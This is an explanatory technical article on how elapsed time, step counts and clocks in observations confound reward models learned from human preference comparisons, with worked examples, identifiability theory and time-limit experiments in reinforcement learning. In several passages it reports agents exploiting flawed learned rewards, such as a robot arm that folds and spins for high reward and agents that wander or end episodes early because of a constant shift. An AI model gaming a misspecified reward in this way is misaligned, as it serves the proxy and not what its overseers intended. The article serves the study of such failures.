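# Elapsed time and step count as confounded inputs to learned reward functions

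## Reward learning from comparisons and the ways time enters it

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot controller or a game-playing program, by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. For many tasks, nobody can write that reward as a formula. In reward learning from comparisons, people instead say which of two recorded behaviours they prefer, and a model, usually a neural network, learns to assign rewards that would account for their answers. The agent then trains on the model's rewards. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used this method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* to train simulated robots and Atari players with between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback, and developers of language models later adopted it.

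A reward model learns from labellers' answers without access to their reasons, so it fits whatever features of the behaviour correlate with those answers. Duration is often one of these features, because good play can prolong a game and a skilled robot may finish early. The model can therefore end up scoring how long a behaviour lasted, or how late in the episode it occurred, when the labeller was judging how good it was. This is not always an error, because people sometimes do care about time. For example, a delivery robot that takes twice as long has done a worse job.

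### Episodes, segments and endings

At each step, an agent receives an observation, picks an action using its policy (the rule that maps observations to actions) and receives a reward. An episode is a sequence of steps from a start to an end, and its length is the number of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onward, often with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor below one so that they count for less. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return.

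The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits*, a guide for users of the Gymnasium toolkit, distinguishes two ways an episode can end. Termination comes from the task itself, as when the agent reaches the goal or the robot falls over. Truncation comes from outside the task, typically from a time limit that the experimenter set for convenience. A time limit that is part of the task, such as the fixed length of a match, counts as termination. After termination the agent can earn no more reward, which *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) represents with an absorbing state, an imagined state that leads only to itself and yields zero reward. A truncated task would have continued, so the learning algorithm should add an estimate of the reward still to come.

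A task has a fixed horizon if every episode has the same length, and a variable horizon if behaviour affects when the episode ends. With a variable horizon, the ending carries information about the task, so Christiano and colleagues removed all variable-length episodes from their experiments.

Labellers usually compare segments, which are runs of consecutive steps cut from an episode, rather than whole episodes. In the 2017 experiments, segments lasted one to two seconds, or 25 steps in the Atari games and 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks. A segment is called early-terminating when the task ends before the segment's last step.

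*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways of scoring a segment. Its partial return is the sum of its rewards. Its regret is how far its decisions fall short of optimal ones, measured in expected return. In a deterministic environment, regret equals the value of the first state minus the sum of the partial return and the value of the last state, where a state's value is the return an optimal policy would collect from it. The paper illustrates the difference with a task in which the agent loses one point per step. Two segments, each two steps long, both have a partial return of −2, although one moves optimally and the other consists only of bad moves. In such a task the partial return is the negative of the step count, so it is the same for all segments of equal length, however good or bad their moves are.

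### The Bradley–Terry model of preferences

Most work on reward learning nevertheless assumes that people choose by partial return. Write $\hat r(o,a)$ for the reward that the model assigns to an observation and an action, and $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ for a preference for the first segment over the second. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, then gives

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}.$$

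This is a logistic function of the difference between the two sums. If the sums are equal, the probability is one half. A lead of one point raises it to 73 per cent and a lead of two points to 88. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings determining the odds of a win.

The fitting loss is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the segment the person chose, summed over all labelled pairs. A choice that the model gave a probability of 88 per cent adds 0.13 to the loss, and one that it gave 12 per cent adds 2.13. Training changes the rewards to lower the total. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each segment and dropped pairs that the labeller could not compare. They also assumed that one answer in ten was random, since people make slips even when the right answer is obvious.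 The loss does not depend on why people chose as they did, so any pattern in $\hat r$ that gives the chosen segment the larger sum will lower it, including a pattern in time.

### Four routes by which time reaches the reward model

A time signal is any input from which a model can infer elapsed time, remaining time or the step count. It may be an explicit number, a position in a sequence, or something in the observation that tracks time. Time can also enter through the sum in the formula above, even when the input contains no time signal.

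Time is commonly given as an explicit number when a task has a real deadline. Two otherwise identical situations differ in value if one has five hundred steps left and the other has five, so Pardo and colleagues gave their agents the remaining time as an extra input, rescaled between −1 and 1. With this input, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to hop and then throw itself forward in the last moments to gain distance. If the time limit is only a convenience of training, that dive is a mistake because it ends in a fall. These experiments concerned the agent's input, but a reward model that reads the same observations also receives the remaining time.

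A model that reads a whole sequence does not need time as a separate input. Recurrent networks process steps in order and carry forward a hidden state, which can encode how many steps have passed. In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) trained a recurrent network on a task in which a treasure changed from a penalty to a prize halfway through, and found elapsed time represented along a curve in the hidden state. Transformers process many steps together and usually get order information from positional embeddings, vectors that encode each step's place in the sequence. The reward model in *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) has a positional embedding for every step of the segment.

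Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, tested what those embeddings do. Their reward model predicts from video how much of a task a robot has completed. For a successful demonstration, the training target is $t/T$, the frame number divided by the total number of frames. A model with an embedding on every frame could predict that target from the embeddings without using the images, so they kept only the first frame's embedding. The version with all the embeddings gave more steadily rising rewards to successful demonstrations of new tasks (a rank correlation of 0.85, against 0.79), but was worse at ranking failed, nearly successful and successful attempts in the right order (0.71, against 0.82). A reward that rises with the frame number suits a successful demonstration but is little help in judging an attempt that goes wrong.

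In this branch of robotics, time is the training target as well as a possible input. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) also uses $t/T$, and *TimeRewarder* (2025) describes a model that predicts how far apart two frames of a demonstration are, as a fraction of its length. Because both targets divide by the length, slow and fast demonstrations end on the same score. The targets preserve the order of events but discard speed, which is useful when speed is irrelevant but a problem if the user wanted the job done quickly.

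Observations that unintentionally act as clocks are harder to spot. A fuel gauge runs down, a level number goes up, and a game score mostly grows as the game goes on. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models directly on the true rewards of Atari games and mapped which parts of the screen affected the output. In the submarine game Seaquest, it was the score display. In Breakout, it was the ball, apparently because the score updates one step too late to reveal the reward. The Seaquest model was using the score to detect the reward more than the elapsed time, but a running total can reveal both. Christiano and colleagues had blacked out the score in all seven of their games, along with the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

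Suppose a reward model gives 0.1 for every step, whatever happens in it, and we sum these rewards over each segment. A 60-step segment totals 6 and a 40-step segment totals 4, so under the Bradley–Terry formula a labeller should prefer the longer one 88 per cent of the time. The part of the sum that grows with the number of steps is the step-count term. A constant added to every step cancels only between segments of equal length. The usual practice of comparing segments of equal length, which Knox and colleagues state as an assumption, therefore keeps the term from affecting the predictions but cannot determine its size. The term does affect a policy trained on the reward over episodes of variable length. If it is positive, the agent gains by prolonging the episode (survival bias), and if it is negative, by ending the episode early (termination bias).

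Some designs remove one way for time to have an effect but leave another. Liang and colleagues cut every video to eight frames before comparing it with another, specifically to keep length from serving as a proxy for quality. Kim and colleagues replace the plain sum with a weighted sum whose weights add up to one. A segment's score is then an average, so a constant reward per step gives a long segment no advantage. But their model still has positional embeddings, and after training it outputs an ordinary reward at each step, which policy training sums as usual.

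### Skill, length and the label

A confounded input predicts the label because the two share a cause, not because the labeller cares about it. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls the resulting error "reward confusion" and cites a well-known case from ordinary reinforcement learning. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and agents learned to run right instead of to get the coin.

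*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) presents the general situation as a causal diagram. Some features of the behaviour have arrows to the true reward, which determines the label together with human noise. Other features have no arrow to the reward but vary with those that do, perhaps because both have a common cause.

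The policy's skill is usually the common cause of episode length and the label. Skill affects the label through the quality of the behaviour the labeller sees, and it also affects how long the episode lasts. These two effects are enough to correlate length with the label. Length affects the label directly only if the labeller cares about speed or endurance for its own sake.

The instructions that Christiano and colleagues gave their labellers contain both cases. For the simulated cheetah, the robot "should move to the right as fast as possible", so speed is part of the objective. For the Atari games, they told labellers to ignore how the agent had reached its situation, including whether it had more lives or was on a later level. But an agent on a later level is probably the better player and will probably play better in the clip, so the level number predicts the label even if every labeller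 follows the instruction exactly.

Comparisons alone cannot show whether the third arrow exists. Someone has to vary length while holding quality fixed, or ask the labellers. Additional, varied data can help when the model's input includes what the labellers were judging, because length then adds no information once quality is known. Tien and colleagues also draw a diagram in which the labeller responds to something missing from the model's input. In that case, length can remain useful for prediction however many comparisons one collects, and using it can help the model fit the labels.

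The direction of the correlation between episode length and performance depends on the task. The maintainers of imitation, an open-source library for reward learning and imitation learning, give two small benchmarks as examples. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and the episode ends when the pole falls, so better play lasts longer. In MountainCar, the agent drives a weak car up a hill and the episode ends at the top, so better play ends sooner. A reward model that learned from CartPole that longer episodes are better would reward a MountainCar agent for staying off the summit. The correlation can also change within a single task. As agents get better at balancing, more of their episodes reach the time limit, and those episodes all have the same length, so length can't predict which of them are better.

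### Prediction, use and exploitation

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether time predicts the label, whether the reward model uses time, and whether a policy trained on that reward exploits it.

Counting how often people chose the longer or later of two segments shows whether the comparisons favor such segments. Testing whether the learned reward depends on the clock requires changing the clock input, leaving the rest alone, and seeing whether the predicted reward changes. Michaud and colleagues ran a similar test with hand-made inputs. When they deleted the goal from the picture in a small grid world, their model gave nearly full reward to an agent that had reached nothing, because it had learned to give high reward whenever no goal was visible. Measuring the effect on behavior requires training a policy and scoring it on the true objective. That effect also depends on what the policy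 can influence, since in episodes of fixed length every policy passes through the same step numbers.

A reward model can predict held-out preferences accurately and still produce a poor policy. Tien and colleagues trained a reward model for a robot arm that had to reach a target, and it predicted 96.6 per cent of held-out preferences correctly. The policy trained on it succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, against 83 per cent for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm folded up and spun, which received a much higher learned reward than the successful policy's behaviour. The misleading inputs were joint angles and velocities rather than time, but high accuracy on held-out comparisons would be no better evidence that a reward model uses a time input correctly.

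When Michaud and colleagues blanked out the Seaquest score, the reward model that had relied on it became much noisier. A policy trained on that noisy reward still reached a return of 540, against 934 for one trained on the true reward. With the score visible, the returns were 712 and 1,746, so the learned reward did worse relative to the true reward than it had with the score hidden.

Long episodes do not prove that a reward model rewards length. Christiano and colleagues found that when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. They attributed this to a reward model that had captured only part of the true reward. A positive step-count term in the reward model could produce similar rallies, and video of the agent would not be enough to distinguish the two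 explanations.

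## Theory of step counts and clocks inside a summed reward

The simplest step-count term comes from a constant. Suppose a model's reward for every step rises by the same amount $c$. The sum over a segment $\sigma$ with $|\sigma|$ steps then rises by $c|\sigma|$, and the difference between two sums in the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$\sum_{\sigma^1}(r+c)-\sum_{\sigma^2}(r+c)=\Big(\sum_{\sigma^1}r-\sum_{\sigma^2}r\Big)+c\,\big(|\sigma^1|-|\sigma^2|\big).$$

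The last term is zero for segments of equal length, so no number of such comparisons can determine $c$. Knox and colleagues set out this result and note that it holds with or without label noise.

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step of a task with a fixed horizon of $T$ steps adds $cT$ to the return of every policy, so their ranking does not change. The ranking also stays the same in tasks that never end. In a variable-horizon task, the constant can change which policy is best.

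### A worked example

An agent stands five steps from a goal. If it walks straight there, it loses one point on each of the first four steps and gains ten on the fifth, for a return of 6. It could also wander until the 100-step time limit, or fall into a pit next to the start, which ends the episode at once with a loss of five points. The table gives the return of each behaviour for three values of $c$.

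| Behaviour | Steps | $c=0$ | $c=+2$ | $c=-3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 5 | 6 | 16 | −9 |
| Wander until the time limit | 100 | −100 | 100 | −400 |
| Fall into the pit | 1 | −5 | −3 | −8 |

The agent's best strategy is to wander when $c=+2$ (survival bias) and to jump into the pit when $c=-3$ (termination bias). Yet all three reward functions make the same predictions for every pair of segments of equal length.

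*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) states the general condition in terms of loops, segments that start and end in the same state. If some loop has a positive total reward, an agent that does not discount can repeat it forever and will never choose to finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent must eventually end the episode. In the example, stepping back and forth earns −2 per loop at $c=0$ and +2 at $c=+2$.

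Discounting weakens the effect. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step and $c=+2$, walking to the goal is worth 11.3 and wandering forever is worth 10, so walking to the goal is still better. With a factor of 0.99, wandering forever is better, at 100 compared with 15.5 for walking to the goal.

### Comparisons that determine the constant

Comparing segments with different numbers of live steps (steps before the task ends) gives information about $c$. If one segment has three live steps and the other has one, the constant shifts the difference between their summed rewards by $2c$.

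Knox and colleagues built such pairs for a grid-world delivery task in which an ordinary move has a reward of −1. They took three-step segments in which the task ended on the last step, dropped the first two steps, and added two steps in the absorbing state at the end. The two versions end the same way and differ only in the original's first two moves. If those are ordinary moves, the original's sum is lower by 2, and someone judging by partial return should choose it 12 per cent of the time. A model with $c=1$ predicts 50 per cent and a model with $c=2$ predicts 88 per cent, so we can use the labels to choose between them.

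Comparisons can identify the reward more fully when segments may have any length. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that unlimited noisy comparisons of this kind then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. These include comparisons of a single step with an empty segment, whose sum is zero, so the share of labellers who prefer the step reveals its reward, including the constant. For example, a step worth −1 would be preferred 27 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length. The constant-shift result partly answers this by showing that the constant is lost if all segments have the same length and none runs past the ending.

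They also consider labellers who compare only whole trajectories. Apart from transitions the agent can never reach, such comparisons determine the reward up to potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\Phi$ is a function that is zero at terminal states and has the same value at every starting state. The added terms cancel along a trajectory and do not affect which policies are optimal. In a task that never ends, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at every step is itself potential shaping, with $\Phi=-c/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere. In a variable-horizon task no single $\Phi$ works, because the same state can be followed by different numbers of steps. Comparisons of whole episodes can therefore reveal the constant in variable-horizon tasks, where it can affect which policies are optimal.

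### Anchoring the scale at zero after the ending

Padding a segment with absorbing-state steps only helps if those steps have a known reward. Knox and colleagues fix it at zero, which prevents the learned rewards from all shifting by the same constant. Steps that labellers prefer to the absorbing state then get positive rewards, and steps they like less get negative ones. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds with artificial labels, removing the early-terminating segments made partial-return learning worse but did not affect regret-based learning. With human labels, removing them severely harmed partial-return learning.

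The anchor assumes that labellers regard the time after the ending as worth nothing. Suppose they instead credit each such step with a value $v$. A segment with $L$ steps, of which $m$ are live, is then worth

$$\sum_{\text{live}} r+(L-m)\,v=\sum_{\text{live}}(r-v)+Lv.$$

The term $Lv$ is the same for both segments and cancels. A model anchored at zero therefore fits these labels perfectly by learning $r-v$ for each live step, which is the same as setting $c=-v$. If labellers think a finished robot can earn two points per step elsewhere, the model learns a reward of $-3$ for an ordinary move instead of $-1$. If they see a finished robot as out of service and count that as a loss of two points per step, the model learns a reward of $+1$ for an ordinary move, and the agent avoids the goal.

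Knox and colleagues raise the first possibility as a weakness of their method, but the extra penalty can be correct. It belongs in the objective if the robot really does move on to other jobs, because slow work delays them, but not if labellers were reacting to a frozen picture at the end of a clip.

### Normalisation, penalties and bounded outputs

Other systems set $c$ as a side effect of normalizing rewards to stabilize training. Christiano and colleagues normalized the learned rewards to zero mean and constant standard deviation, noting that comparisons do not determine the rewards' offset. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change which policy is best, but subtracting the mean sets $c$ to minus the average reward of the steps used to compute that mean.

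Suppose those steps come from early training episodes of 20 moves, in which the agent loses one point on each of the first 19 moves and 50 points in a crash on the last. The average is −3.45, so an ordinary move earns +2.45 after normalisation and the agent is rewarded for wandering. If the steps come from successful five-step walks to the goal, the average is +1.2 and an ordinary move earns −2.2. The same human comparisons can therefore lead to extra steps being rewarded or penalised, depending on which episodes are used to compute the average. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem because their episodes all had the same length.

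A penalty on squared rewards has much the same effect, since the $c$ that minimises $\sum_i (r_i+c)^2$ is minus the average of the $r_i$. *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) uses such a penalty while learning a Q-function (the expected return after taking a given action in a given state) directly from comparisons. In a task that never ends, adding $c$ to every reward adds $c/(1-\gamma)$ to the Q-function, or $100c$ at a discount factor of 0.99. Without the penalty, the estimates could keep rising and training might never converge. Hejna and Sadigh add that the penalty helps reinforcement learning by centring rewards near zero.

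Knox and colleagues mention a third method, a tanh function that limits each output to between −1 and 1, which rules out large constants. Within that range, the initial weights and the spread of the other rewards can determine the constant's value. Knox and colleagues object that papers using these methods do not discuss the assumptions about the task behind their choice.

The constant matters less in the usual training of language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) notes the same invariance and shifts the reward so that answers written by labellers score zero on average. The policy in that system receives the learned reward once, at the final token (Knox and colleagues, 2023). Long and short answers therefore each receive $c$ once, and any length bias in the learned reward must come from how the reward model scores the text. If training summed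 a reward over each turn of a conversation, the constant would again favour longer or shorter conversations.

### Regret and the identifiability theorems

Regret depends on the constant even when segments are equally long. In the example above, a single move towards the goal and a single move away from it both have a partial return of $-1+c$, so the partial-return model predicts a tie for every $c$. But moving away wastes that step and the step needed to come back, so its regret is $2(1-c)$ when $c$ is below 1. A labeller who judges by regret picks the move towards the goal 88 per cent of the time if $c=0$ and 73 per cent if $c=0.5$. At $c=1$ wasted steps don't reduce the return, and above that an agent with unlimited time gets the highest return by never reaching the goal.

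Knox and colleagues formalize this as a theorem. They assume a dataset in which every pair of segments of a given length appears infinitely often. A preference model is identifiable if every reward function that best fits this dataset has the same optimal policies as the reward function that generated the labels. They prove that the regret model is identifiable whenever labellers choose the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly on ties. A reward function that reproduces all the choice frequencies must rank the segments by regret in the same order as the original reward function. The top-ranked segments are those with zero regret, which contain only optimal actions, so the ranking determines which actions are optimal in each state.

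Partial return fails the test in variable-horizon tasks because of the constant, and in some tasks it also fails when labels contain no noise. In a simplified version of one of their counterexamples, an agent can leave the starting state through an exit with a reward of −5 or take a route of two steps with a reward of −2 each. The longer route is better, with a total of −4. If each of its steps has a reward of −3 instead, its total is −6 and the exit is better. A labeller who compares single steps without error prefers a step on the longer route to the exit in both cases, so the labels are identical.

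Bradley–Terry noise solves this problem. The labeller now prefers the ordinary step 95 per cent of the time in the first case and 88 per cent in the second, so the frequencies determine the size of the gap, though not the constant. Penalties of four points per step and seven for the exit have the same gap as two and five, and produce the same label frequencies, but they make the exit the better choice.

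The third failure arises when segments are one step long. The discount factor then has no effect on partial return, so the labels contain no information about how much to discount later rewards.

The regret theorem requires labellers who can recognise good decisions, and assumes that the learning algorithm can measure regret exactly. Most systems fit summed rewards anyway. Knox and colleagues report in a 2023 paper that if people actually judge by regret, such a system learns an approximation of the optimal advantage. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but a fitted approximation may be off by a constant, which brings back the bias towards or against ending the episode.

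They tested this in 90 small grid worlds, comparing an agent that used the fitted function as a reward with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which agent did better in 73 of those. In a separate test on 30 grid worlds, adding absorbing-state steps to the data moved the best action's value closer to zero but not all the way, so the anchor reduces the bias in such systems but does not guarantee its removal.

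### An explicit clock

Now suppose that the model can read the step number $t$ and adds $bt$ to the reward at each step. For a segment of $L$ steps that starts at time $t_1$, the clock contributes

$$b\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}(t_1+i)=b\Big(Lt_1+\frac{L(L-1)}{2}\Big).$$

If the other segment has the same length and starts at $t_2$, the second part cancels and the clock shifts the comparison in that segment's favour by $bL(t_2-t_1)$. For two 25-step segments that start at steps 100 and 300, a slope as small as $b=0.0002$ gives the later segment a one-point advantage, which turns an even choice into a 73 per cent preference for it. With $b=0.001$, the preference is above 99 per cent.

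Unlike $c$, the slope affects how well the model fits segments of equal length, so training will adjust it. If better segments tend to come from later in the episode, a positive slope lowers the loss. A sampling rule that always takes the later segment from the better episode would create this pattern on its own.

Over a fixed horizon of $T$ steps, the clock adds $bT(T-1)/2$ to every policy's return, so the clock alone does not change how policies rank. If the agent can affect the episode length $n$, the clock adds $bn(n-1)/2$, which grows with the square of the length.

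This can make the problem hard to notice. In the earlier example, let $c=0$ and $b=0.02$. With a limit of 100 steps, wandering returns −1 and walking to the goal returns 6.2, so the agent behaves well and a test would find nothing wrong. With a limit of 200 steps, wandering returns 198, so the agent wanders instead.

A clock can also do harm over a fixed horizon if it interacts with the state. Suppose the model adds $bt$ at step $t$ only while a robot is holding an object, and the robot can hold it for three of ten steps, numbered 0 to 9. Holding it during the first three steps earns $b(0+1+2) = 3b$, while holding it during the last three earns $b(7+8+9) = 24b$, so the robot learns to wait if $b$ is positive.

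A learned reward can also use the clock to fit labels that depended on something else. If the clock accounts for all of the preferences, the rest of the reward is flat and the policy has nothing to learn from. If the clock stands in for only some features, the trade-offs between features will be wrong. For example, if it replaces accuracy but not smoothness, the reward will give accuracy too little weight relative to smoothness. The agent cannot change the clock over a fixed horizon, but it can sacrifice accuracy for smoothness.

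### When more data removes an irrelevant clock

A correlation between time and quality does not by itself make a model use the clock. Suppose labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula with a true reward that ignores time, and the model can represent this reward. Labellers split evenly between two equally good segments from different times. A model with a nonzero time slope predicts an uneven split and has a higher loss. With enough such pairs, the slope goes to zero, however closely time and quality are correlated elsewhere in the data.

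The argument holds only if some segments are good for their time and others are bad for their time. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, call this condition positivity, which requires every combination of the relevant features to have some chance of appearing. If two features always change together, no amount of data can separate their effects. If they almost always do, separating their effects is possible in principle but takes a lot of data. In a linear model with two inputs, a correlation of $\rho$ multiplies the number of comparisons needed for a given precision by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, which is about 5 at a correlation of 0.9 and 50 at 0.99.

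Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how correlation between features in the training data affects a reward model's accuracy, using answers from language models. They generated labels from a reward that gave one quarter of the weight to truthfulness and three quarters to following instructions, and varied the correlation between the two. On test answers for which the correlation was negative, accuracy was 64.5 per cent after training on uncorrelated features and 57.8 per cent after training at a correlation of 0.9. On new answers that resembled the training data, the drop was much smaller, from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. Both features counted towards the reward, so the experiment did not test an irrelevant input, but a clock that correlates with skill creates the same shortage of informative pairs.

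Large datasets may contain less variety than their size suggests. Tien and colleagues trained the reward model for their spinning robot arm on 52,326 comparisons, which is exactly the number of pairs that 324 trajectories can form, so the dataset probably contained far fewer separate behaviours than labels. Even with that many comparisons, the model rewarded the wrong behaviour. When they removed the irrelevant inputs, the policy improved drastically.

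They also found that noisy labels led to worse policies, even when accuracy on held-out comparisons stayed as high as with perfect labels. This doesn't contradict the theorems in which noise reveals the size of reward differences, because those theorems assume unlimited data and noise of exactly the right form. A model trained on a finite sample can still fit accidental patterns.

The argument fails, even with unlimited data, if the model cannot observe a feature that labellers use. Suppose that labellers judge by a quality $u$ that is hidden from the model and tends to rise by $a$ per step. If each unit of quality adds $w$ to the true reward, a clock with a slope near $wa$ will improve the model's predictions, and more data will confirm that slope. Tien and colleagues give an example in which the substitute is not a clock. They trained a reward model for a feeding robot without letting it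 observe the food. The resulting policy succeeded in 4 per cent of attempts, because the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food. When the reward model could observe the food, the policy succeeded in 97 per cent of attempts. A policy that could not observe the food but trained on the true reward succeeded in 99 per cent, so only the reward model needed to observe the food.

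The argument also fails if length or timing influences the labellers. The slope is then part of how they choose, and more data will make its estimate more accurate, even if they prefer longer clips only because more happens in them.

The choice of labellers can add distortion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use "confounding" for cases where a labeller's trait affects both what they see and what they prefer. For instance, if patient people chose to label the long episodes, a model could learn that slow play is acceptable late in an episode, even though only those labellers thought so. Assigning clips to labellers at random would prevent this.

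### Summing and averaging

A preference model can score a segment by its average reward per step instead of its total. This only divides every score by the same number if the segments have equal length, but it changes the role of time if their lengths differ, as the table shows. Each entry is the amount by which a constant or a clock favours segment 2, where segment $i$ has $L_i$ steps and starts at $t_i$.

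| Term added to each step | Summed reward | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Constant $c$ | $c(L_2-L_1)$ | 0 |
| Clock $bt$, equal lengths $L$ | $bL(t_2-t_1)$ | $b(t_2-t_1)$ |
| Clock $bt$, same start $t$ | $b(L_2-L_1)\big(t+\tfrac{L_1+L_2-1}{2}\big)$ | $\tfrac{b}{2}(L_2-L_1)$ |

Averaging removes the step-count term from the comparison. But when two segments start at the same time, a clock still favours the longer one, because that segment reaches later times.

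Averaging also makes the constant impossible to learn, whatever the segments' lengths. Policy training usually sums the reward over episodes, so it then uses a constant that no comparison could have determined. Segments that terminate early help determine it only if the average includes the padded steps after termination, because every segment then has the same denominator and the score is a rescaled sum.

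The two scores also correspond to different preferences. A ten-step segment that earns ten points has a higher total than a five-step segment that earns six, but a lower average. The total suits a user who wants as much as possible from each episode, while the average suits one who cares about the rate of work. A system could also use the average in policy training, so that adding a constant to each step's reward would raise every policy's score equally. In the worked example at $c=+2$, walking to the goal would average 3.2 points per step and wandering would average 1, so the agent would go to the goal.

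## Controlled experiments in which time belongs to the task

Hiding time from the whole system would be a mistake in many tasks, even though a reward term that depends only on time, harmless over a fixed horizon, can spoil a learned reward when the horizon varies. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Pardo and colleagues, who used known rewards and varied only the information about time available to the agent and how the learning algorithm treated the time limit.

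A time limit can be part of the task or only a way to restart the agent in varied situations during training. If it is part of the task, the return counts rewards only up to the last step, $T$. If it only truncates the episode to restart the agent, the return also includes the rewards that would follow the cut-off, although the agent never collects them in training.

### Update targets for the two cases

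Many reinforcement learning algorithms learn a value function $\hat v$, which estimates the return from each state. After a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, the algorithm moves its estimate for $s$ towards a target $y$. The target usually includes the current estimate for $s'$, a practice known as bootstrapping. If the deadline is real, the target is

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{at every ending, including the time limit}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s',\,T-t-1) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

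The second input to $\hat v$ is the number of steps left, and Pardo and colleagues call an agent that receives it time-aware. If the limit exists only for training, the target is

$$y=\begin{cases} r & \text{at termination}\\ r+\gamma\,\hat v(s') & \text{otherwise, including at the time limit.}\end{cases}$$

They call this second method partial-episode bootstrapping.

Suppose a robot earns one point per step for as long as it keeps walking, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the task never ends, a walking robot's state always has a value of 100. If the task has a real deadline, the same state has a value of 95 with 300 steps left and 9.6 with 10 steps left. An agent that can't observe the time must use one estimate for both situations, so it learns a value in between. In a task that involved balancing a pendulum on a cart, an agent that observed the time learned that the expected return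 falls as time runs out, while an agent that didn't observe it learned a constant.

The in-between value also depends on what the agent does. Episodes end in the starting state once every $T$ steps if the agent stays there throughout, and never if it always moves away. The environment therefore seems to change as the policy changes during training.

### Tasks with a real deadline

The simplest example is the Last Moment problem, which has two states. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for one point. It cannot leave B, and every further step there loses a point. The best strategy is to wait in A and jump on the last step, for a return of 1. An agent that cannot observe the time, and always makes the same choice in A, must either jump immediately or never jump. In a ten-step episode, jumping immediately gives a return of −8, so never jumping is better,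 with a return of 0. Choosing at random in A doesn't improve on this if the episode has three or more steps.

In the Two-Goal Gridworld, the agent gets 50 points for reaching the goal in one corner and 20 for reaching the goal in the opposite corner. It loses a point for each move but none for staying put, and the episode ends when it reaches a goal or after three steps. The time-aware agent learned to go to the nearest goal if it could get there in time and otherwise to stay put. The time-unaware agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time.

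The cause is an error in the value estimates. A cell next to the larger goal is correctly worth 49. In the other cells, the time-unaware agent bootstraps from the next cell on two thirds of its moves, and on the remaining third the episode ends. It therefore learns

$$v(s)=-1+\tfrac{2}{3}\,\gamma\max_{s'}v(s'),$$

where the maximum is over neighbouring cells. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cell two steps from the larger goal is worth 31, one three steps away 20, and one four steps away 12. The last figure should be zero, because the agent cannot cover four steps in three moves and would do best to stay put.

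In the Queue of Cars task, the best action can change as time runs out. The agent is behind a slow line of traffic, nine places from an exit that is worth one point. At each step it can wait, which moves it forward half the time, or overtake, which moves it forward 80 per cent of the time but has a 10 per cent risk of a crash that ends the episode. If the agent is one place from the exit with one step left, it should overtake, which gives it an 80 per cent chance of success, compared with 50 per cent if it waits. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if that fails, which gives it a 90 per cent chance, compared with 88 per cent if it overtakes at once. Time-aware agents learned to adapt to the time left. Time-unaware agents learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position, and the mixtures differed between training runs.

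Pardo and colleagues also compared time-aware and time-unaware agents trained with PPO on 19 simulated control tasks. Knowing the remaining time significantly improved performance and stability. With a discount factor of 0.99, the time-unaware agents often kept up at first and then stopped improving, because better agents reach the time limit more often and so receive more contradictory updates. Without discounting, their training often diverged. In the Hopper task, the time-aware agent learned to dive at the last moment, while the time-unaware agent without discounting learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

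Agents often do reasonably well without a clock. The time limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or their observations may already indicate elapsed time, for example through the distance travelled. An experiment that finds no benefit from adding a clock may therefore have compared two agents that could both infer the elapsed time.

### Limits used only for training

With partial-episode bootstrapping, a Hopper agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In the gridworld, the same change to the update target made the agent always go for the 50-point goal, which is the best policy when time is unlimited. In another task, a ball pushes a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In tests of 1,000 steps, the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than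 standard PPO.

Confusing the two kinds of ending can also make old data misleading. Many algorithms store past steps in a buffer and train on them repeatedly. Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier result in which larger buffers badly slowed learning in a gridworld with a 200-step limit. When they bootstrapped at the limit, buffer size had almost no effect.

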